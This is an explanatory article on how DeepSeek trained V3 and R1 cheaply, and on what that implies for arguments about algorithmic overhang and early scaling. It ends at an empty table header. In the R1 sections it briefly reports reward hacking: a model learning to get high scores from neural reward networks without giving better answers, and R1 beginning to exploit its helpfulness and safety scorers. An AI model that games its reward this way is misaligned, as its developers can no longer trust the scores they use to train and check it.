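# DeepSeek's low-cost models of 2024–2025 as evidence about algorithmic overhang

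## What an overhang is, and why DeepSeek became a test of early scaling

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company. In late December 2024 it released V3, a large language model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which starts from the same base model and adds training in step-by-step reasoning. Both came close to the leading American systems on many benchmarks, and the training cost DeepSeek reported for V3 was small by industry standards. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters.

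The releases fed into a debate that AI forecasters had been having for more than a decade about "overhangs", stocks of unused potential that could lead to a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave a smaller overhang as one reason to prefer that advanced AI arrive sooner rather than later. On that view, heavy spending on hardware now removes the potential for a sudden jump later. DeepSeek's results raised doubts about this, because if a company with fewer chips could nearly match the leaders, perhaps years of spending on hardware had still left unused potential in the algorithms.

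### Hardware overhang and algorithmic slack

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. A hardware overhang is a stock of chips large enough that AI capability can jump quickly once developers find the right algorithm or become willing to spend the money.

The older discussions are about the algorithm. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon imagined that computing power keeps getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. By the time somebody writes it, cheap hardware is everywhere, and the new system can run in a great many copies at once. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes first, the hardware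 to run it is still expensive, and the first powerful systems stay rare. Modern neural networks are closer to the many-copies case because training them takes far more hardware than running them. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors and could run it on about eight.

Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) concerns companies' willingness to spend on larger models. Writing soon after OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared, Jones estimated that the compute for training it cost about $5 million. By his count, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent some $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital projects, so any of them seemed able to afford a model a hundred times larger straight away, at $1 billion or more. Cheaper hardware might add another factor of ten. He thought that technology investment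 at its 2020 level could support a scale-up of 100 to 1,000 times in the very near future. He did not expect data to be much of an obstacle, but thought that networking half a million chips might be. Chip supply might be another, since GPT-3 had needed about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly datacentre sales and several companies scaling up a hundredfold could have exhausted the rest.

Nine months later Jones called his own post "shrill", as nobody had publicised anything close to a hundredfold increase. He still believed that an overhang of several orders of magnitude existed, but he had misjudged how hard it would be to convince the people who controlled the budgets. A large overhang is therefore not enough for rapid progress unless something also leads people to use it quickly.

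The terminology has caused much confusion. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a March 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, says researchers use several incompatible definitions. When its author asked friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls that definition useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough. Another LessWrong post, *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, is based on the belief that the human brain uses a far better learning algorithm than today's networks, and that cheap hardware could run this algorithm at scale within years of its being published. A commenter pointed out that other people call this a *hardware* overhang, and the poster agreed.

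Algorithmic slack is the efficiency that AI systems could still gain on existing hardware from better methods. An algorithmic overhang is slack that is large enough, and can be used quickly enough, to cause a sudden rise in capability. Slack can exist for decades without an overhang if researchers use it up steadily.

Some of the slack lies in methods nobody has found, and the rest in known methods that no laboratory has yet combined, debugged or tried at large scale. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* made a similar distinction when he listed two ways the world might already be in an overhang. In the first, current algorithms plus "obvious things to try" would reach human-level AI with less effort than a Manhattan Project. In the second, they would not, and a few major insights remain to be discovered.

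If DeepSeek made large savings using published techniques, then its rivals were leaving known methods unused, and they can adopt those methods too. This would tell us little about how much undiscovered methods could save, which nobody can measure in advance. A new idea with a large effect would be more suggestive, but it would still be hard to tell whether finding it means that there are more to find or that one fewer remains.

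### The argument for scaling early

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI wrote that it preferred a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. A gradual transition, it argued, would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening and put regulation in place. OpenAI also thought that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, would be easier to make safe if it were slower.

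*Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the statement, quotes the passage on overhang in full. The passage sorts possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff is fast or slow. Many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. To them, shorter timelines seemed better for coordination and more likely to bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

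Readers disagreed about what this meant. One objected that if AGI comes very soon, laboratories will not yet have pushed compute to its limits, so the overhang will be large. Another replied that OpenAI must have been thinking of a halt, perhaps for ten years, after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The argument is easier to defend on this interpretation, but it is also narrower, because a reason not to stop and then restart is not necessarily a reason to go faster.

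Written out, the early-scaling argument needs at least the following premises.

1. *The hardware overhang is smaller now than it will be later.* *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* offers this as plausible and lists events that could enlarge the overhang: advances in computing technology, a sudden inflow of capital, or a moratorium on large training runs.
2. *The stock of chips grows whether or not AI companies buy them.* If their purchases pay for the new chip factories, early scaling builds up the very stock it is supposed to use up. One commenter on OpenAI's statement raised this against Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, who was by then raising money for chip manufacturing.
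3. *A laboratory that waits can quickly make up the lost ground.* AI Impacts contrasts a model in which capability springs back to the curve it would have followed with one in which progress merely resumes at its old rate, and places the truth somewhere in between. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better for a team that did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.
4. *A slower takeoff is worth the years it costs.* The usual reason is that safety researchers get more out of a year near the end, when they have powerful models to study and a clearer view of the danger. The *Short timelines* post concedes that longer timelines might still bring the larger safety gain.
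5. *No other stock can produce a comparable jump.* Using up spare hardware makes progress gradual only if there is no algorithmic overhang behind it.

OpenAI's passage does not address the fifth premise, as a commenter in the LessWrong discussion noticed. He thought algorithms would add to the effect of hardware, since a ten-year delay would also bring ten years of better methods and put dangerous systems within reach of small projects. That is true only if research on methods continues while developers stop building large models.

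Gains from hardware and algorithms also multiply, which makes the fifth premise less secure. A method that is ten times as efficient makes every chip ten times as useful, however many AI chips the world has. Buying more chips doesn't shrink that factor, and it raises the level that AI reaches when the method arrives. However, AI Impacts notes that some algorithmic improvements become available, or worth using, only at larger scale. If most are like that, scaling early uses up algorithmic slack along the way, and the premise looks safer.

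OpenAI has since moved further towards gradualism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company now sees AGI's development as a continuous process rather than a single dramatic moment.

### Measuring an efficiency gain

We can measure DeepSeek's efficiency improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improved method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance.

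Suppose a laboratory's old recipe needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a new recipe reaches it with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The compute-equivalent gain is 4. The laboratory can keep the score and use a quarter of the compute. Or it can go on using 10²⁵ FLOP and get a better model, one that the old recipe could have matched only with 4 × 10²⁵. That last number is the effective compute:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × physical compute

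If the laboratory also triples its physical compute, its effective compute rises twelvefold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the same definition under the name "compute efficiency gain" but warns that this definition is a simplification because it treats the gain as equal at every scale.

Effective compute also gives a rough idea of how large an algorithmic overhang would have to be to cause a sudden takeoff. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff as the distance from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2022) to AGI. Its best guess for that distance is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold gain would cover about 15% of the distance, and a hundredfold gain, released all at once, would cover half. On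 this measure, modest savings would not be enough for a sudden takeoff.

A laboratory can often use the same efficiency improvement to make either a cheaper model or a better one. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress means efficiency gains that raise the best capability anyone has reached. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a case of the same ability at lower cost, and adds that developers can generally convert training efficiency into new capability by training a larger model.

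But a company that is catching up has help the leader lacked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways for a laboratory with little compute to compete: inventing better methods faster than its rivals, copying their methods, or training on their models' outputs (loosely called distillation). Only invention gives it a chance of overtaking them. A follower also knows that the goal is reachable. Epoch AI compares this with the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory's breakthrough the others realise they can do it too and put their effort there.

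A cheap model that matches an older, expensive one is therefore evidence only of catch-up progress when taken by itself. To show frontier progress, someone has to use the cheap model's methods with more compute and beat the best existing system.

### Why January 2025 looked like a test

V3 first drew attention from specialists. Its widely repeated training cost was $5.576 million, although DeepSeek had said, in a passage Stratechery quotes, that this excluded earlier research and experiments. R1 reached a far larger audience. *On DeepSeek's r1* described it as the first serious challenge to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, slightly worse than o1 but much cheaper. On 27 January, a week after R1's release, shares of Nvidia and other chip-related companies fell sharply.

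Investors and commentators had taken the models' efficiency to mean that AI would need fewer chips. SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip industry, noted in *DeepSeek Debates* that a month earlier people had worried that scaling had stopped working. Now they worried that algorithms were improving too fast, yet both were seen as bad for Nvidia. Researchers at the large laboratories mostly rejected the inference that AI would need fewer chips. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, a collection of reactions, Noam Brown of OpenAI calls algorithmic breakthroughs and scaling complementary: a breakthrough bends the curve that relates performance to compute, and scaling moves further along it. Epoch AI also argued against the inference in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less*.

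DeepSeek matters to the early-scaling argument because it achieved near-frontier results on limited hardware after its American competitors had spent several years scaling as fast as they could; the demand for chips is a side issue. If the argument is right, those years should have done more than any others to remove the overhang from AI. Whether DeepSeek's result counts against the argument depends on where the saving came from, which may differ between V3 and R1.

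The first possibility is that the saving was far ahead of trend. DeepSeek would then have found, or been the first to combine, methods that the leading labs lacked, and V3 would have needed much less compute than other models of the same date to reach the same capability. The leading labs, with their much larger clusters, would adopt those methods within months, and the best available capability would jump by more than their spending could explain. This is the outcome that would damage the fifth premise.

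A saving in line with the trend would be much less remarkable. The compute needed for any fixed level of capability falls every year, so a later model should be cheaper to train, and the only surprise would be which company built it. There would still be unused room for efficiency gains, but developers would be using it up steadily. Nobody knows the trend precisely, though. An Epoch AI estimate that Forethought cites has the training efficiency of language models doubling about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Epoch AI has since published one of its researchers' best guess of around 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, which also counts training done after the base model. A tenfold saving over a model one year older would therefore be well ahead of the trend by the earlier estimate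 but would match the later one.

The remaining possibility is that the saving depended on other people's earlier work, including published methods, the knowledge that a reasoning model was possible, and perhaps the outputs of rival models. In that case, one would expect DeepSeek to stay close behind the leaders without passing them, and to do best in areas where they had already succeeded. Its low cost would not prove that the first developer could have built such a model cheaply, because the earlier, expensive models helped make the saving possible. Early scaling would then have done little to cause or prevent a jump in capabilities at the frontier, but it would have let many more developers reach the same level sooner.

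## How DeepSeek-V3 was trained so cheaply

DeepSeek released V3 with a technical report describing the model's design, training methods and the chip time of the final training run. According to DeepSeek (2024), the run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for less than two months. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips.

The cost of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes multiplied by the price of each FLOP, and a new method can reduce either. Other methods don't change the cost of the run but produce a better model, or one that needs less memory when it is used. V3 uses all these kinds of methods, so only some of them explain its low training cost.

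V3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. The list passes through 61 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step processes each token separately.

### Multi-head latent attention

In the attention step, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and the result determines how much of each earlier token's value it uses. V3 does this in 128 parallel "heads", and each key or value in a head is a list of 128 numbers.

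When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. With standard attention and V3's dimensions, the cache would need 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, that is about 4 megabytes per token across all 61 layers, or 400 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens.

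Multi-head latent attention makes the cache much smaller. The model multiplies each token's 7,168 numbers by a learned matrix to get a "latent" list of 512 numbers, and the cache stores this list instead of the keys and values for all the heads. Two more matrices can turn the list back into keys and values. The model doesn't have to rebuild the keys when it runs, because engineers can merge the rebuilding matrix into the one that produces the queries. The usual way of encoding a token's position would prevent this, so DeepSeek put the position into a separate key of 64 numbers that all the heads share.

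The cache then holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes each, over 61 layers, that makes 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepSeek paper, gives the same figure for V3 and 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024.

Llama uses an older solution, grouped-query attention (2023), in which several heads share one set of keys and values. It developed from multi-query attention (2019), in which all heads share one set. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, note that both older methods perform worse than standard attention, whereas DeepSeek reported that its own method performs better. They find DeepSeek's result surprising because the compressed matrices contain less information than the full ones, and they suspect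 that the separate position key is responsible. DeepSeek has not published an ablation, an experiment that would remove or replace this key to measure its effect.

Latent attention first appeared in DeepSeek's previous model, V2, in May 2024, and needs no special hardware. It mainly makes V3 cheaper to run, especially on long texts, and does little to reduce the cost of training.

### Fine-grained mixture of experts

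In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single large feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

All but the first three of V3's 61 layers use a mixture of experts. Each of these 58 layers has 256 experts and a router, which scores every expert for the current token and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the outputs of those eight, weighted by their scores. Every token also passes through one shared expert, which can learn what is useful in most contexts so that the other 256 do not all have to.

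The dimensions in the technical report imply that each expert has about 44 million parameters. With 257 experts in each of 58 layers, the experts account for about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token passes through nine experts per layer, which amounts to about 23 billion parameters across the 58 layers. The attention steps and other parts bring the total to 37 billion, so V3 uses about 5.5% of its parameters on any one token.

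Training FLOP depend almost entirely on the active parameters. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the dense Llama 3.1 405B.

The basic idea dates back to at least 2017, when Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a sparsely gated mixture-of-experts layer for language models. Google researchers developed it further in GShard (2020) and Switch Transformers (2021). Among the open-weight models listed in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Mixtral 8×7B picks two of eight experts and uses 28% of its parameters per token, and DBRX picks four of sixteen and uses 27%. DeepSeek's V2 already used only 9%.

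DeepSeek's own contribution, published in January 2024, was to use more and smaller experts. If a layer has 16 experts and each token uses two, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting every expert into four lets each token use eight of 64 for the same number of FLOP, which gives about 4.4 billion possible combinations, so the router can match the experts to the token much more closely.

The technical report doesn't establish how much compute the mixture-of-experts architecture saved, because it doesn't compare a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data. In the report, the V3 base model scores higher than Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, but the two companies used different training data, and DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and programming text for V3. V3 leads by 12.6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Llama is slightly better at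 predicting ordinary text from a collection called the Pile. Some of the apparent saving from the architecture may therefore be due to the data.

### Balancing the experts

A router trained without any balancing constraint may send most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn very little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. To prevent this, developers usually add an auxiliary loss to the training objective, which penalizes uneven use of the experts. If the penalty is too strong, it makes the model worse by pushing tokens away from the experts that suit them best.

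V3 balances the load across its experts mainly by giving each one a bias, which the router adds to that expert's score when choosing the top eight. After each training step, the system lowers the bias by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by 0.001 for underloaded ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks; the weights in the final sum still come from the original scores. DeepSeek also kept a very small auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

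DeepSeek compared the bias method with pure auxiliary losses at two model sizes: 15.7 billion parameters, trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and 228.7 billion parameters, trained on 578 billion tokens. The bias method scored higher on most benchmarks. Its largest gain was 6.1 points, on a programming test at the larger size.

However, a further experiment suggests that the bias term isn't essential. In models of about a billion parameters, the prediction error was 2.258 with an auxiliary loss that enforced balance within each text, and 2.253 with either the bias method or an auxiliary loss that enforced balance only across a whole batch of texts. At three billion parameters, the error was 2.085 with the first method and 2.080 with the other two. The improvement seems to come from the looser requirement, which lets some experts specialise in, say, mathematics. DeepSeek researchers had published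 the bias method in August 2024, and it runs on any hardware.

### Multi-token prediction

A language model normally learns by predicting the next token. During training, V3 also predicts the token after that, which provides more training signal from the same text. An extra module with a single transformer layer makes this second prediction by combining the main model's internal representation with the next token. Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues had proposed multi-token prediction earlier in 2024, using separate outputs to predict several future tokens in parallel. In DeepSeek's version, each prediction builds on the one before.

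DeepSeek tested this at the same two sizes, but this time trained the larger model on 540 billion tokens. The table gives some of the results for both methods. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, HumanEval is a programming test, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Bias balancing, small model | Bias balancing, large model | Multi-token prediction, small model | Multi-token prediction, large model |
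|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.727 → 0.724 | 0.656 → 0.652 | 0.729 → 0.729 | 0.658 → 0.657 |
| MMLU | 51.0 → 51.8 | 68.3 → 67.2 | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |
| HumanEval | 22.0 → 22.6 | 40.2 → 46.3 | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
| GSM8K | 27.1 → 29.6 | 70.7 → 74.5 | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| MATH | 10.9 → 11.1 | 37.2 → 39.6 | 10.7 → 12.6 | 38.6 → 39.8 |

The 9.2-point rise on HumanEval amounts to about 15 more correct answers, since the test has only 164 problems. The larger model got slightly worse on MMLU with either method, and ordinary text prediction barely changed. Wang and Kantarcioglu also point out that DeepSeek's ablation doesn't account for the training time the extra module takes. For V3 itself, this overhead is probably a few per cent, since the module adds one layer to the model's 61 and a second pass through the output stage.

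DeepSeek can remove the module after training, so that it adds no computation when V3 runs, or keep it to generate text faster. If kept, the module predicts a second token, which the main model then checks. These predictions are correct 85% to 90% of the time, which lets V3 produce 1.8 times as many tokens per second.

### Training in 8-bit numbers

Most developers at the time trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format. This doubles the theoretical speed of those multiplications and saves memory.

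Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values. Software has to scale each table of numbers so that the largest one fits, and a single unusually large number then pushes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled small groups of numbers separately, so that an outlier affects only its own group. The groups were strips of 128 numbers for the data passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for its parameters.

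A second problem was that the H800's FP8 circuits keep only about 14 bits of the running total when adding up the thousands of products in a matrix multiplication. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the attention calculation and the routers, at higher precision.

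To test FP8, DeepSeek trained a model of about 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one of about 230 billion on 0.9 trillion, each once in FP8 and once in a 16-bit format. The prediction error with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version. But a small change could make training fail. When DeepSeek scaled some of the training signals in blocks rather than strips, the training of a 16-billion-parameter model broke down.

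Researchers had published methods for training in 8-bit floating point (FP8) by 2019, and several groups had applied them to language models by 2024. DeepSeek claims to be the first to have shown that FP8 training works on an extremely large model. It needs fairly recent hardware, since Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported FP8 only since the H100 generation of 2022. Running the finished model is less demanding. Zuo and colleagues at Huawei served R1, which has the same architecture as V3, on Huawei's Ascend chips using 8-bit integers. They found its accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

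### DualPipe

Mixture of experts saves FLOP but creates a lot of traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so every token's data had to travel to the chips that held its experts and back. Links between servers carried 50 gigabytes a second, less than a third as much as links inside a server. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

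DeepSeek reduced the traffic between servers by sending each token to at most four of them, and used a scheduling method called DualPipe to overlap most of the remaining traffic with computation. Training consists of a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one batch of text with the backward pass of another, so that calculations for one can run while data for the other is in transit.

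DeepSeek divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips that work like stations on an assembly line, and some groups sit idle while the line fills or empties. DualPipe also reduces this idle time. In the standard schedule, the idle time is proportional to one less than the number of groups, here 15. DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends, which lowers this factor to one less than half the number of groups, or 7.

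DualPipe has drawbacks. It needs two copies of the model's parameters, and DeepSeek's communication software took up 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip. Wang and Kantarcioglu report that other researchers later found a way to cut the schedule in half and avoid feeding the pipeline from both ends.

DeepSeek published no ablation of DualPipe's effect on total training time. If communication takes as long as calculation, fully overlapping the two would halve the time, but that is an upper limit on how much DualPipe could shorten training, because earlier systems could already overlap them partly. Pipelined training of this general type dates from 2018, and DeepSeek credits a 2023 paper with the idea of splitting the backward pass to reduce idle time. DualPipe doesn't require a new kind of chip. It is most useful where the links between chips are slow, as they are with the H800.

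### Which savings were old and which were new

| Method | What it saves | Earlier idea | DeepSeek's version | Recent hardware needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory when the model runs | Multi-query attention, 2019 | May 2024 | No |
| Fine-grained mixture of experts | Training FLOP, and FLOP when the model runs | Sparsely gated experts, 2017 | January 2024 | No |
| Balancing by a bias term | Some training FLOP, indirectly, through a better model for the same compute | Auxiliary losses, by 2020 | August 2024 | No |
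| Multi-token prediction | Some training FLOP, indirectly; time when the model runs | Parallel prediction of several tokens, 2024 | December 2024 | No |
| FP8 training | Cost per FLOP, and memory during training | 8-bit floating-point training, 2019 | December 2024 | Yes, H100 generation (2022) or later |
| DualPipe | Cost per FLOP, through less idle time | Pipelined training, 2018 | December 2024 | No |

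Sparse experts, the method that saves the most training FLOP, also draws on the oldest research. The idea was public seven years before V3, and using it didn't require any chip released since then. The two methods that aim to get a better model out of the same compute were both new in 2024, and their measured effects are modest. The general idea of FP8 training was public, but making it work at this size took a good deal of engineering that nobody had published.

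Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued the methods used to train the base models of V3 and Llama 3. DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 he lists for V3. He thinks this overstates the company's share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

Most of the efficiency improvements that V3 used had therefore already been published. It is less clear whether the leading American laboratories had left them unused. Meta had left at least some of them unused, since Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish their training methods in this detail, and Barnett had to leave such companies' models out of his count. Some of these companies may have been using similar methods before DeepSeek did.

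### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

A forward pass takes about two FLOP for each active parameter and each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which makes six in total. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the compute was roughly:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another in the attention step. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion FLOP per token gives a total of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead.

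DeepSeek reports that training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one H800 chip), or 2.664 million for all 14.8 trillion tokens. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the later training that turned it into a chat assistant took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The dollar figure is chip time converted at a plausible price, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek actually paid.

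Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2.664 million GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, which is respectable but not extraordinary. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times V3's total. Llama also needed about 10 times as many FLOP per token on a training set of similar size, so nearly all of the difference in chip time comes from V3's smaller number of FLOP. FP8 and DualPipe were still important, but they seem to have done little more than offset the communication overhead of mixture of experts.

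The $5.576 million leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments. The report describes larger and smaller test models for load balancing, multi-token prediction and FP8. If each was a separate run, they would have taken about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in total, by the same rule of six FLOP per active parameter and token. That is nearly a fifth of the final model's compute, or about $1 million at the same price. DeepSeek's unreported experiments must have added to the cost, and so did the work on V2.

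The 5,000 GPU hours for later training probably also leave out the computing used to build an internal version of R1, whose answers made up part of V3's training data in that stage. When DeepSeek tried this distillation on an earlier model, V2.5, the score on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, rose from 74.6 to 83.2. DeepSeek doesn't say in the report whether the 5,000 hours include building that version of R1, but 2,048 GPUs would use them up in about two and a half hours, which seems far too short to build it.

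### Checking the compute against standard formulas

Some readers doubted that DeepSeek could have trained V3 with so little hardware. In November 2025 Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, tested the claim with standard formulas for the compute that a transformer needs. For a model with *L* layers, *d* numbers per token and texts of *n* tokens, his estimate of the training compute per token is:

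*L* × (6*nd* + 36*d*²)

With 61 layers, 7,168 numbers per token and texts of 32,000 tokens, this gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole run. Press converts that to about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million. DeepSeek's figures are 2.8 million GPU-hours and $5.6 million. He attributes the dollar gap to his assuming a lower price per FLOP.

The match in hours is partly luck. Press counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation instead of the usual two, which halves his total. He also assumes that DeepSeek did most of the training on texts of 32,000 tokens, when it used about 4,000 for all but the last stages, and this makes his total too high. With both errors corrected, his formula gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which agrees with the figure based on DeepSeek's own count per token. At the chip speed he assumes, that would take 3.4 million hours, about a quarter more than DeepSeek reported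 for the base model. This is still close enough to make the reported chip time believable.

The check is limited by its reliance on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens. Anyone can confirm the model's size by downloading it, but if DeepSeek had understated the token count, the formula would underestimate the compute accordingly.

Press's formulas also can't explain why V3 performs so well, and he says they do not directly bear on performance. They would give the same compute for a dense model of 38 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens, however well that model performed. V3 presumably does better than such a model because of its 634 billion other parameters, its training data and what it learned from R1, but the formulas cannot separate the effects of these. To measure V3's compute-equivalent gain, somebody would have to train an older type of model on DeepSeek's data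 until it matched V3's scores, then compare the FLOP used to train each model.

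## How R1 gained reasoning ability at small extra cost

DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, which had learned only to predict text. Most of the added training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. DeepSeek first trained the base model this way without fine-tuning it on worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. It then used R1-Zero's answers to help train R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes both models. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version with a supplement that gave the training cost for the first time.

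### Training R1-Zero by checking its answers

DeepSeek trained the model on questions from areas such as mathematics, programming and logic, where software can check the result. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A mathematical answer got a reward of 1 if its result matched the known solution and 0 if it didn't, while code had to pass a set of tests. The model got a second reward for keeping its reasoning and final answer in separate, marked parts. DeepSeek didn't grade the reasoning itself. It also didn't use a neural network to score these answers, because in long training a model can learn to get high scores from such a network without giving better answers.

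The algorithm that turns the rewards into parameter changes is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek researchers had published it in early 2024. It judges each answer against the other answers to the same question. If answer *i* has the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the reward for format. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the four correct answers more likely and those of the other twelve less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so the update raises the probability of its tokens more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is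 zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how much one update can change a token's probability. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

The usual algorithm for this kind of training, proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017), needs a second network to predict how well an answer will turn out. That network is typically about as large as the model, so GRPO saves a lot of memory and computation by using the group's mean score instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on a model of 16 billion parameters, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its default settings but nearly as well after tuning. GRPO made the training cheaper and simpler, but R1-Zero's results probably didn't depend on it.

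The run took 10,400 steps, during which R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. Over the run, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when DeepSeek had the model answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer.

R1-Zero's answers also became much longer, although DeepSeek didn't reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, as the model rechecked its own steps more often. Accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the improvement came from letting the model write more.

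### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese, and often did not follow instructions. DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained R1 in four stages.

1. *Cold start.* DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the result.
2. *First reinforcement learning.* This worked as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
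3. *Rejection sampling and fine-tuning.* The model from the second stage wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
4. *Second reinforcement learning.* For 1,700 steps, DeepSeek again rewarded correct answers. In the last 400 steps it also used neural networks that scored helpfulness and safety. It kept this part short because the model began to exploit them.

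The table shows how scores changed, with OpenAI's o1 for comparison. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, Codeforces scores are programming contest ratings, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
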